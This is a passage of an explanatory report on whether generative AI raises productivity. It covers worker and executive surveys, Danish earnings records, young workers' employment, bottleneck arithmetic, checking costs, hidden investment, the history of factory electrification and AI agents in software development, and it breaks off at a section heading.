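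Counting every hour equally may understate what the savings are worth, because managers' time usually costs more than average. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* series for managers shows savings of 3.5% in early 2026, up from 2.6% a year earlier. To account for differences in the value of time, the St. Louis Fed combined the 2024 data with wages in a standard model of production and estimated that time savings of 1.4% raised productivity by 1.1%. At the same ratio, savings of 2.16% would raise productivity by about 1.7%.

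### Where the saved time goes

The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points out that some estimates of AI's economic effect assume workers put all their saved time to productive use. Bank of Korea economists Suh and Oh (2026) tested that assumption in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* by asking 5,512 Korean workers about time and output separately. In the survey, conducted in May and June 2025, respondents chose their main tasks from a list for their occupation and reported how AI had changed the weekly hours each one took. They then rated their current output on a scale where output before AI was 100.

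People who had used AI for work in the previous week saved 3.8% of their working time on average, which comes to 1.4% across all workers. About half of these users saw little or no change, while a few saved more than 20%. Less experienced workers saved more.

Suh and Oh found almost no relationship between saving time and producing more (a correlation of 0.008). The share of work time that users spent on breaks or idle rose by 1.3 percentage points, and the researchers conclude that workers took the gains mainly as leisure. Users who saved more time were also more satisfied with their jobs, even when their output hadn't changed.

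The conclusion is plausible, but the correlation is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Suppose two translators both become 10% faster. One translates the same number of pages and takes longer breaks, and so reports saved time but no extra output. The other works the same hours and translates more pages, and so reports extra output but no saved time. Both have become more productive, but the one who saved more time produced less extra output. Average output can therefore rise even if the correlation is near zero.

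The 1.3-point increase in leisure is more direct evidence, but it accounts for only a third to a half of the time users saved, depending on how much of the day they were actively working before. Another 36% of users said their output had fallen, and two-fifths of those said they weren't yet used to AI. If inexperience explains the drop, pass-through could rise as people gain practice.

By contrast, in a survey of Danish workers reported in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), 85% of AI chatbot users said they moved saved time to other tasks, about 30% said they spent more time on the task where they had saved it, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks. (People could choose more than one answer.) Workers may not like to admit taking breaks, even in a research survey. Moving to another task also doesn't guarantee more output, as in the imaginary claims office,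 where files still waited for an assessor.

### Denmark's earnings records

The Danish study is the strongest test so far of whether AI use affects pay and hours, because Humlum and Vestergaard could compare workers' answers with what employers had reported to the tax authorities. They worked with Statistics Denmark to invite 115,000 people to take a survey in late 2024, and received about 25,000 complete responses from workers at 7,000 workplaces. The respondents all worked in one of 11 occupations in which chatbots should be especially useful, including accountants, customer support specialists, journalists, software developers and teachers.

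Employers made a large difference to how much people used AI:

| What the employer did | Ever used AI at work | Used it daily |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% | 7% |
| Encouraged use | 76% | 18% |
| Encouraged use, bought a company chatbot and gave training | 93% | 28% |

In the last group, 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. Workers' enthusiasm may partly explain the pattern, but the researchers compared people of similar age, sex and experience within the same occupation. The results also held after accounting for the firm's size, age and productivity.

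AI also created work. About 8% of users whose employers had taken no initiative on AI reported entirely new tasks, compared with about 17% where employers had taken some. Roughly a third of the new AI-related tasks involved checking AI's output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and another quarter involved fitting AI into the workplace. Some of the new work fell on people who don't use AI. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot reported new work because of chatbots, mostly from monitoring and responding to students' use. Looking for AI-written homework, for example, can offset the time a teacher saves by using AI for lesson plans.

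Humlum and Vestergaard measured AI's effect on pay using difference-in-differences, a method that compares how two groups' outcomes change over time. Suppose that in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, a future AI user earned 52,000 kroner a month and a similar non-user earned 50,000. Two years later, they earned 54,600 and 52,500. The user earned 4% more both times, so the estimated effect of AI is zero.

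AI users earned 4% more than comparable non-users, or 9% more if their employers encouraged AI, but these gaps existed before ChatGPT. Through December 2024, the study found no effect on earnings or recorded hours and ruled out average effects larger than 2%. Total hours at workplaces that encouraged AI didn't change relative to other workplaces either. The study also found no earnings effect among people who used AI every day or said it saved them more than an hour a day. When asked, 97.7% of users said AI had not affected their earnings.

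AI could have raised output even though the study found no effect on pay. The researchers had company accounts only up to 2022, so they couldn't test whether firms that adopted AI produced or sold more. A modest output gain could also have raised pay by less than the 2% limit. If Danish users saved 5.4% of their hours, as American users did in late 2024, and half of that became output, they would produce 2.7% more. If their employers then passed on three-fifths of the gain, pay would rise by only 1.6%. If all the saved time had become output and most of the gain had gone to workers, pay would have risen enough to detect, so the study makes that combination unlikely.

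The method can also miss effects that reach everyone, because the pay gap between users and non-users would stay the same if AI changed both groups' pay by the same amount. Humlum and Vestergaard think such effects were small, partly because 99.5% of non-users reported no effect on their earnings. A more serious limit is that the records stop at the end of 2024, before AI agents came into wide use.

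One outcome did change, as AI users were more likely to have moved into a new occupation, often in IT support or office work. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. People often change jobs to earn more, so AI can't explain the whole difference, but it may have helped some of these users do work they had little training for.

### What executives report

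About nine in ten of the nearly 6,000 executives surveyed in *Firm Data on AI* reported that AI had no effect on jobs or productivity over three years. Yotzov and colleagues defined productivity as sales per employee and offered five answers, from a large fall to a large rise. Counting a small effect as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%, they estimated an average productivity gain of 0.29% across all respondents over the three years. The average effect on employment was essentially zero.

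In the worker survey, Americans reported saving 2.0% of their hours in late 2025, while US executives reported an average productivity gain of less than 0.3%. If both figures are right, no more than roughly a seventh of the saved time had become extra sales.

The true fraction could be much higher, because an executive might easily overlook a small gain. If every firm that reported no effect had actually gained 1%, the average would be nearly 1.2%, and pass-through would be more than half. Executives may also see little of what AI does for their staff. They used it themselves for about 1.5 hours a week on average, and 28% didn't use it at all.

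For the next three years, the executives predicted a productivity gain of 1.4%, an increase in output of 0.8% and a fall in employment of 0.7%. Spread evenly, the productivity gain is a little under half a percentage point a year, close to what recent American time savings would add if they passed through fully to productivity. American executives predicted a larger three-year gain of 2.25%. Individual expectations varied widely, with 60% of executives expecting no effect on productivity and 12% expecting a gain of more than 5%.

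The surveys behind these forecasts have a strong record of predicting firms' sales and employment a year ahead. Executives can base those predictions on their order books, but they have no comparable experience with AI. Their opinions are also changing, with British executives raising their three-year forecast from 1.5% to 1.9% in less than a year. American workers expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%, while American executives expected AI to reduce it by 1.2%.

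Another survey suggests that the productivity gains executives perceive can exceed those reflected in revenue. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 American executives, most of them chief financial officers, around the end of 2025. On average, the executives believed AI had raised productivity by 1.8% that year. When the researchers instead calculated the gain from the executives' answers about how AI had changed revenue and employment, they got about 0.8% in finance and other highly skilled services, and about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and less skilled services.

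Baslandze and colleagues think the difference probably reflects delayed sales and quality improvements that revenue doesn't capture. Optimism could also explain it, and the survey doesn't show which explanation is right. If delayed sales are the reason, the calculated gains should catch up. The executives expected those gains to roughly double in 2026, with a larger increase in finance. In a May 2026 revision, Baslandze and colleagues described AI adoption at most firms as shallow and consisting mainly of buying subscriptions.

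When executives discuss AI and productivity with investors, they also talk mostly about future gains. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) used a language model to sort sentences from about 490,000 earnings calls, in which companies discuss their results with investors. About 95% of the sentences that linked AI to productivity referred to future gains, compared with roughly three-quarters of other sentences about productivity. The calls end in 2025, so they don't show whether more firms have since begun to report gains they have already made.

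In the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment*, some businesses in the bank's part of the Midwest and South already report that AI is helping them expand capacity and output with their existing staff.

### The claim that 95% of organisations got nothing

*The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report from MIT's NANDA research project, gave a much more pessimistic figure, stating that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. Newspapers repeated the figure widely. The research combined interviews at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders at industry conferences and a review of more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. None of these is a random sample of businesses. If the 5% that succeeded came from the 52 organisations, that would be two or three organisations.

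The report's definition of success was also strict. It mainly covered custom AI tools built for particular tasks, which had to move beyond a trial and produce a measurable financial result. A firm whose staff saved two hours a week with ChatGPT could count as having no return. The report is useful evidence that many early corporate projects stalled, but it can't support an estimate for all organisations. *Firm Data on AI* is a much better source, with over a hundred times as many firms as the interviews. Even there, a firm that answered "no impact" may still have gained something.

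### Signs in the productivity statistics

American productivity has grown faster since ChatGPT appeared. It rose by about 1.4% a year from 2015 to 2019 and by about 2.2% a year from late 2022 to mid-2025, a difference of a little over 0.7 points. The time saved by using AI rose from almost nothing to 1.8% of work hours over the second period, also about 0.7 points a year. If all the saved time became extra output, AI could explain nearly the whole acceleration. The surveys of executives make that hard to believe, so the match in size may be a coincidence.

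A better test is whether productivity sped up most in the industries where AI saved the most time. In *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) found that industries with time savings one percentage point higher had productivity growth 2.7 points further above their pre-pandemic trend, according to SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy*. The correlation was 0.32, so differences in time savings account for about a tenth of the variation between industries.

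This is evidence in AI's favour, because we would expect to see it if workers were turning saved time into output. But the effect is too large for saved time alone to explain. Even if all the saved time became output, an extra percentage point of time savings should raise productivity by only about one point. Either AI helps in ways that workers don't report as saved time, or productivity growth also sped up for other reasons in the industries that use AI most. Information companies, for example, use AI heavily and may have become more productive by cutting staff they had hired too quickly during the pandemic. Bick and his co-authors caution that the correlation doesn't establish cause.

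National productivity figures are too noisy to show whether time saved with AI has raised output. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in March 2026 that productivity had grown at an annual rate of 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025, and Quartz (2026) reported a rate of 0.3% for the first quarter of 2026. If half the time saved became extra output, it added 0.27 points over a year. The bureau's March revision alone raised its estimate of average growth in the current business cycle by 0.2 points, mainly because people had worked fewer hours than first estimated.

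Economists also track total factor productivity, the part of output that the amount of labour and capital doesn't explain. It is closer to what AI should improve than output per hour, which a firm can also raise by buying more machines. Total factor productivity grew by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed, after an adjustment for how intensively firms were using their workers and equipment. That counts against a large AI effect in that year but doesn't rule out a small one, because something else could have slowed productivity at the same time, and these estimates change as new data arrive.

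### Young workers in exposed jobs

The clearest change in the labour market is among people early in their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to follow the same set of firms up to June 2026. These firms had between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. They divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with, and compared the two most exposed groups with the other three.

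Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end, compared with 110 if employment had kept pace with the other occupations. This 19% shortfall is the study's main figure. Most of it came from reduced hiring, and pay hardly adjusted. The figure does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

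Older workers in exposed occupations show no comparable gap. Employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so AI has not caused widespread job losses. This fits the Census finding that few firms had cut jobs because of AI.

Several details point towards AI as a cause of the gap for young workers:

- It appears where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Where they mostly use it to assist workers, employment is flat or rising.
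- It remains after the researchers exclude technology firms and computer occupations.
- It kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, which weakens the theory that expensive borrowing caused it.

SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues nevertheless stress that their results are descriptive. Exposed and less exposed occupations already followed different paths before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for the education each occupation requires. That could mean graduates have fared badly in recent years for reasons unrelated to AI, or that AI mainly affects graduates' work. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data, which include relatively few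 small firms.

The study's largest weakness is that it has no data on which employers use AI. Brookings, a think tank, explains that research of this kind combines measures of AI exposure or use with employment records by occupation. In such data, a bank that has automated its junior analysts' work looks the same as one that has banned chatbots if both employ the same kinds of people.

Humlum and Vestergaard could make that distinction. In Denmark, employment of early-career workers also fell in several exposed occupations, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged AI use. Nationally, early-career workers' share of jobs in the 11 occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. Encouraging AI use could have lowered that share by at most about a third of a percentage point at the workplaces that did so. About 43% of workplaces did, so their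 encouragement could account for at most 0.14 points of the national fall, or less than a quarter.

This is good evidence that firms did not simply adopt chatbots and then stop hiring juniors, at least in Denmark before 2025. It is weaker evidence about the United States in 2026. The American gap has widened by four points since July 2025, after the Danish data end, and AI has become much better at junior work in the meantime. Employers might also hire less because they expect AI to do the work soon. Comparing adopters with other firms would miss this effect, because firms that don't yet use AI can hire less for the same reason.

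Falling junior hiring may also reflect a productivity gain that surveys of time savings miss. If an accounting firm handles the same number of clients with eight trainees instead of ten, its output per hour rises while its total output stays the same. The surveys don't count the hours two more trainees would have worked as time saved, because they only cover people who have jobs.

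## Why changing work processes takes longer than signing up

AI can save an employee hours without helping the employer finish its work much sooner, because most work passes through several steps and AI speeds up only some of them. Suppose a consultancy takes ten days to deliver a report, two of which go to drafting. If AI makes drafting ten times as fast, that step takes 0.2 days and the whole report takes 8.2, which is only 18% less.

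### Steps that AI doesn't speed up

For steps that follow one another, there is a simple formula. Let f be the share of the total time that goes into steps AI helps with, and s the factor by which AI speeds them up. Then

new time = old time × (1 − f + f/s)

and the process becomes shorter by f × (1 − 1/s). In the example f is 0.2 and s is 10, which gives 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up. Even instant drafting would save only 20%. To halve the ten days, AI would have to help with steps that take up more than half of them.

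Measured speed-ups are usually far below tenfold. In *AI and jobs*, a review of research up to September 2025, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) found productivity gains of about 20% to 60% in controlled trials and 15% to 30% in field experiments. A 30% gain in drafting would shorten the ten days by less than 5%. Those studies tested older models, mostly on simple tasks, so today's gains are probably larger. But speeding up a step that is already fast saves little, and going from ten times as fast to a thousand times would cut the total time by only about two more percentage points. Better models help more when they take on steps that people used to do, because that raises f.

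The formula doesn't cover overlapping steps. If the consultancy drafts the report while waiting five days for the client's accounts, faster drafting may save no time. The formula also describes how long one job takes, while total output depends on the step with the least capacity. Suppose a laboratory comes up with ten hypotheses a month and can test ten. If AI doubles the number of hypotheses, the laboratory still tests ten a month, and after a year 120 are waiting. It gains only if the larger selection lets its scientists choose better hypotheses to test.

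Something similar seems to be happening in science. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google researchers, surveyed 637 American and British scientists. They reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, roughly three times what a typical American user saves, and they put most of that time back into research. Yet 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that nearly a quarter named physical experiments or data collection as the constraint, and that the share was closer to a third in the physical sciences and engineering.

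The scientists came from online panels, which may over-represent frequent AI users, and nobody checked the hours they reported. A laboratory with more ideas can choose better ones, so a longer backlog doesn't prove that discovery has stalled. However, the survey didn't measure the quality of the hypotheses, and about half of the scientists said AI encouraged them to take on safer projects.

Usage records also suggest that AI helps scientists mainly with desk work. In *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study of 1,819 academic scientists, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI can propose many new drug molecules, but testing them remains slow and expensive.

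### Checking what AI produces

Using AI often adds a step to the work, which is checking its output. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 89% of the scientists who saved time with AI spent more than a tenth of the saved time on checking, and 46% spent more than a quarter. Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking has just over five left.

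How hard it is to check an answer depends on the field. A computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but a biologist has to run an experiment to check whether a predicted protein works, which means making the protein and testing it in a living system.

Whether AI saves time on a task depends on how long checking takes, how often the output is wrong and how long mistakes take to fix. Suppose a clerk needs 60 minutes to write a document and 15 minutes to check one written by AI, and has to rewrite one in ten from scratch. Each document then takes an average of 15 + 0.1 × 60, or 21 minutes. If a better model is wrong only once in a hundred times, the average falls to 15.6 minutes, so a tenfold drop in errors saves only 5.4 minutes per document. The clerk saves much more by checking only one document in ten, which brings the average below two minutes, but then about nine in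 every thousand documents go out with an uncaught mistake.

So a more reliable model saves a lot of time only after someone decides that people can check its work less. The rules of a pilot in Utah set in advance when checking will decrease. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), an AI system from Nolla Health has been able to prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit since 5 October 2026. It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews each decision after it is made. From then on, the physician checks only a weekly sample.

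After the hundredth patient, people no longer have to wait for a physician, but the physician still reads every case. The physician's workload falls only after the five-hundredth patient.

Five hundred cases are enough to reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. By a statistical rule of thumb, if a system makes no serious mistakes in n cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, or 0.6% after 500 cases. To show that serious mistakes happen less than once in 10,000 cases, the company would need about 30,000 patients without a serious mistake. Mistakes that rare may not matter much for acne creams, but they would for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose.

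Because Utah's thresholds count patients instead of months, a popular service could pass both of them quickly. The resulting evidence would cover only acne, though, and regulators would need new evidence before letting AI start patients on riskier drugs. (Utah already lets another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications, but those patients have a prescription to begin with.)

### Data, privacy and liability

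AI can't help with a step until it has access to the information that step requires. In the imaginary claims office, an assistant that drafts letters needs only what the clerk pastes in, but a system that checks whether a policy covers a claim needs the policy, past claims and payment records. Those may be stored in three programs that each identify the same customer differently.

*The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 22.8% of American factories used any AI in 2021. Factories that already had newer infrastructure, such as cloud computing, were more likely to use it, but an older on-site computer system made little difference. Factories that had been more productive in the past were no more likely to use AI. Managers most often cited cost and the lack of a suitable use as barriers, followed by a lack of expertise. Finding a use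 has probably become easier since then, because language models can handle many tasks that the AI of 2021 could not.

Connecting the data may also require legal permission. Before an outside company's AI can process patient records, an American hospital must generally sign a contract that commits the company to protecting them. European law gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. An insurer could therefore connect AI to its claims system in a week and still need months to settle which decisions a person has to make.

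The firm also remains responsible when AI gets something wrong. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom its website chatbot had misinformed about discounts for bereaved travellers, rejecting the airline's argument that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The sum was only a few hundred dollars, but a chatbot can give 10,000 people the same wrong answer before anyone notices, many more than a single clerk's mistake would affect.

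Delay can be sensible. Yu and colleagues cite a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which gradual adoption is best when nobody yet knows how much damage a technology might do, because later adopters can learn from earlier ones. Among the large American companies that Yu and colleagues scored for 2025, 85% of banks had AI in particular products or operations, but no bank or insurer had made it central to the whole business. Strict regulation may be part of the reason, although the scores can't show that.

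### Investment that the statistics miss

Removing bottlenecks takes complementary investment. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains why this investment can make a firm look less productive than it is. Accountants list a new computer as an asset, but mostly don't list the months employees spend working out how to use it.

A hypothetical company has 100 employees who bring in $10 million a year. In the second year, ten of them stop serving customers and rebuild the company's main process around AI. In the third year, they go back to serving customers, and the new process raises sales.

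| Year | Sales | Sales per employee | Value of the new process, at cost | Everything the company produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.0 million | $100,000 | None | $10.0 million |
| 2 | $9.0 million | $90,000 | $1.0 million | $10.0 million |
| 3 | $10.5 million | $105,000 | None | $10.5 million |

Sales per employee fall by 10% in the second year and then rise by nearly 17% in the third. The company doesn't become less productive in the second year, because the ten employees are producing something that the accounts leave out. In the third year, the same people and machines appear much more efficient, but part of the improvement is a return on the $1 million invested in the new process.

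Across an economy, the error depends on how quickly the investment is growing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues show that, for one kind of technology,

understatement of productivity growth = h × i × (growth of investment − growth of the capital stock)

where h is the hidden investment that goes with each dollar of visible investment, and i is visible investment as a share of output. Suppose firms put 1% of the economy's output into AI equipment and software, and every dollar comes with two dollars of hidden work. If this investment is growing by 40% a year and the stock of AI capital by 25%, measured productivity growth is too low by 2 × 0.01 × 0.15, or 0.3 percentage points. That is about as much as AI would have added to American growth in the year to early 2026 if half of the time workers saved had become output. Once investment grows more slowly than the stock, the sign flips and the statistics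 overstate growth.

Earlier technologies also came with hidden investment. In the published version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimate that American productivity would be 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017 if the hidden investment that accompanied computers and software were counted. They infer hidden assets from share prices, reasoning that investors must be paying for something when a company is worth more than its visible assets. This method can't distinguish hidden investment from overpriced shares. Slow productivity growth can't confirm the theory by itself either, because a disappointing technology would also produce it.

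The dip in productivity can also be real. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used Census Bureau data from 2017 and 2021 on tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses. Plants that used more AI were less productive at first, even though they had chosen to use it. Unfinished goods piled up, plants bought more robots and some workers lost their jobs. About half of the productivity loss at older plants came from abandoning management practices that had worked well.

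Over the next four years, early adopters grew faster on average. Among younger plants, those whose AI use was one standard deviation higher had about 2% more growth in output per worker. But the figures for these later gains include only businesses that survived, so they overstate the average gain. The study covers industrial AI from before ChatGPT, such as systems that predict demand or spot defects. A language model that drafts emails is much less likely to disrupt a production line, though one that takes over ordering or scheduling could.

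### Profits at large companies

Yu and colleagues looked for a J-curve in the accounts of S&P 500 companies from 2016 to 2025. They compared each company's net profit margin, the share of revenue it keeps as profit, with its own margin in other years and with other companies' margins in the same year. Outside the technology sector, margins were 2.7 percentage points lower when a company had AI in particular products or operations than when it reported no AI use of its own, and 12.6 points higher when AI was deeply embedded. A company that keeps $12 of every $100 in revenue before using AI would keep about $9 when it has AI in particular products or operations, and later about $25 when AI is deeply embedded.

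The second figure is hard to believe as an effect of AI, because it would mean that AI doubled the profits of an ordinary company. Only 19 companies outside technology had reached the deepest stage, so a few unusually successful ones could produce the result. The result also depends on the method. When companies were simply compared with each other, not tracked over time, the deeply integrated ones had slightly lower margins than those without AI, and chance could explain the difference.

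The early dip also depends on which companies are compared. When Yu and colleagues compare companies only with others in the same sector and year, the dip shrinks to 1.7 points, which could be due to chance. Technology companies show no clear dip, and their margins were about 5 points higher at the deepest stage.

The study found no clear link between AI and revenue per employee, so if AI did raise profits, it probably did so by lowering costs or supporting higher prices. Companies whose profits were already rising may also have been able to afford more AI. Yu and colleagues found no clear link with capital spending either, probably because most companies rent AI from cloud providers. Those fees count as running costs and reduce profit immediately, which would fit an early dip. The results fit the J-curve theory but are weak evidence for it.

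### How factories changed from steam to electricity

Factory owners a century ago could also buy a new technology without changing how they worked. In *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), the historian Warren Devine describes how one engine in a steam-powered factory turned metal shafts beneath the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. Owners built factories with several floors to keep the shafts short, and placed machines where the shafts could reach them. The shafts had to turn even if only a few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop work throughout a building.

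Many owners began by replacing the steam engine with a large electric motor and keeping the shafts. This saved some energy, but energy was a small part of their costs, and materials still moved through the building along the same awkward route. Later they used smaller motors for groups of machines, and eventually one for each machine. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build lighter factories on one floor, and stop one machine without stopping the rest, changes that produced most of the gains.

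The full change took about forty years. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, dates the point when their share passed half to roughly two decades later. Devine's figures put it at 78% by 1929. David explains that many owners had steam-powered factories that still worked well, so scrapping them made no financial sense. Architects and engineers also needed time to learn how to design the new kind of factory.

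Productivity gains followed the rebuilding after a long delay. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn't Technology Sped Up Productivity?* reports that American productivity grew by less than 1.5% a year for the first 25 years after the electric motor and the internal combustion engine appeared. The growth rate then doubled for ten years from 1915. David found that the spread of electric motors could statistically account for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. Other changes, including better roads and mass production methods, arrived at the same time, so the gains can't all be attributed to electricity.

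In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied how 25 technologies spread between countries over two centuries. They plotted each country's use of a technology as a curve over time, which shifts right if the technology arrives later and down if its eventual use is lower. They found that the delay between a technology reaching rich countries and reaching poor ones has become much shorter, but the gap in how intensively countries use it has widened.

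For example, one country might get tractors thirty years after another and end up with half as many per farm. Mobile internet might reach it only three years late, but use might level off at a fifth of the other country's. The arrival date would be a poor guide to how much people eventually used each technology. The same may be true of AI, which reached much of the world within months. But Comin and Mestieri compared countries with very different incomes, and the reasons poor countries use a technology less may not apply to two banks in the same city.

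### Management

Europe and the United States make a closer comparison, because both are rich and people in both can sign up for most of the same assistants, but Americans use AI more at work. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared surveys of workers and firms from 2025 and 2026 and found large gaps in use between the United States and Europe, and also within Europe. Differences in the workforce and the mix of firms explain an important share of these gaps. For example, a country with many banks will use more AI than one with many hotels, even if banks use AI equally in both countries and so do hotels.

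Bick and colleagues also found that adoption is closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage workers to use AI, as in Denmark. This link shows why equal access to an assistant need not lead to equal use. It doesn't prove that better management would close the gap, because well-run firms may also attract people who are keen on new tools. The link between AI use and faster productivity growth in American industries is about equally strong in Europe.

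Use can differ just as much within one company. *Barriers to GenAI Integration During Large-Scale Agile Transformation* (Moe, Berntzen and colleagues, 2026) examines TV 2, a Nordic broadcaster with about 1,000 employees. In one editorial unit, 92% of survey respondents used AI and 56% used it daily. In another, 59% used it and 18% used it daily. Staff attributed the difference to each unit's culture and the kind of content it made.

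One software team at TV 2 wrote its own guidelines for AI but carried out none of the trials it had agreed were worthwhile. One developer used AI throughout the work, while another distrusted it. Their disagreement grew worse after a fault in the live system appeared to come from AI-written code. The sceptic started examining the enthusiast's work more closely, and other developers became reluctant to review code they suspected AI had written. The enthusiast eventually stopped pushing for AI.

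The researchers chose this team because it illustrated the barriers well, so it isn't typical, but it shows a problem that a better model would only partly solve. The developers had the tools and agreed that AI would matter, but they had no shared rule for who should check AI-written code or what to do after a mistake. Moe and colleagues conclude that AI worsened existing problems with trust and coordination rather than creating new ones.

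### Whether AI can speed up its own integration

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect long delays. The main objection is that AI can do much of the integration work itself, whereas electric motors could not redesign a factory. An AI agent can write software that connects two databases, match inconsistent customer records, and draft new procedures. Some agents can also use existing programs by clicking and typing on screen, so a firm may not need to build a connection at all.

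This could greatly reduce the cost of complementary investment. In the example of the 100-employee company, ten employees spent a year rebuilding the process, which cost $1 million in lost sales. If agents did most of the work and needed only two employees for three months, the company would lose $50,000, or 0.5% of a year's sales, and its J-curve would be almost flat.

But integration is also a process, so the bottleneck formula applies to it. Suppose an insurer needs a year to build AI into its claims handling, and agents make the technical part of that work ten times as fast.

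| Stage | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting the software | 4 months | 0.4 months |
| Cleaning and matching records | 2 months | 0.2 months |
| Legal and privacy approval | 3 months | 3 months |
| Trial run and staff training | 3 months | 3 months |
| Total | 12 months | 6.6 months |

The project becomes 45% shorter, a large gain, but it would still take six months even if the technical work were instant. These figures are invented, and the share of time spent on technical work will differ between firms. A small online shop with two employees and no regulator might spend nearly all its time on technical work, so agents could remove most of its delay, while a hospital might spend most of its time on approvals and trials.

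Agents can help with the other stages too. They can draft a privacy assessment in an hour, but the person legally responsible still has to read it and decide. They can test a new claims process on thousands of old claims overnight, which would find many mistakes before any customer sees them. But these tests can't show how customers will react to the new process or whether fraudsters will learn to exploit it, and some mistakes are discovered only when a customer appeals months later.

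Having agents use existing screens is the fastest route, but it may bring smaller gains. An agent that clicks through the same forms as a clerk, in the same order, leaves the process unchanged, as electric motors did when factories used them to turn the old shafts. An agent that logs in as a clerk can also see everything the clerk can, so the questions about privacy and liability remain. But rearranging software is much cheaper than rebuilding a factory, so a firm that starts this way could redesign the process a few months later, whereas a factory owner might have waited twenty years for an old building to wear out.

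New firms can avoid some of the delays because they have no old process to replace. That may partly explain why younger factories did better with AI in the study by McElheran and colleagues. But a new insurer still needs a licence, capital and customers who trust it to pay claims.

It is too early to measure how much agents have shortened integration. The share of S&P 500 companies that had AI at production level or deeply embedded rose from 5% in 2022 to 21% in 2025, but two-thirds of them were technology companies, and the data end before agents came into wide use. Some of the remaining delays can also be shortened. Managers who would normally take six months to approve a project may take two weeks if a competitor starts cutting prices, and a regulator can set a lower threshold, but neither can shorten a clinical trial that has to follow patients for two years.

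## Software development as a case of fast and deep adoption

Software development is the strongest evidence that firms can integrate AI quickly. In 2022, programmers began using AI to complete lines of code. Four years later, some companies have AI agents write most of their code and have reorganised the work around directing and checking those agents.

### From suggestions to agents

Programmers save their changes to a program in batches called commits. When a piece of work is ready, they open a pull request to ask colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the main version. From time to time, the team packages that version for users as a release. Many teams do this on GitHub, a Microsoft-owned website that stores code and tracks changes to it.

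*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes how AI entered the steps of software development. GitHub Copilot, launched in June 2022, suggested code as the programmer typed. After ChatGPT came out that November, programmers also pasted questions into chatbots and copied the answers back. Neither tool changed the order of the work, so a programmer who lost them would have worked the same way, but more slowly.

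In early 2025, companies began releasing agents that could search a whole project, edit several files, run the tests and try again if a test failed. The programmer watched and approved the changes. That May, GitHub added an agent that worked unsupervised. Programmers could assign it a task as they would to a colleague, and it opened a pull request with the result.

The development process changed when agents began to run and test code, because programmers could then hand over a whole task and return to check the result. *When AI builds itself*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, supports this timing. The amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged stayed flat through 2024, even though engineers already had chatbots. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code, and climbed faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer.

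Claude now also reviews every proposed change to Anthropic's code before engineers can merge it. This is process integration, since without Claude the company would need other reviewers and would ship far less code.

### How much code AI writes

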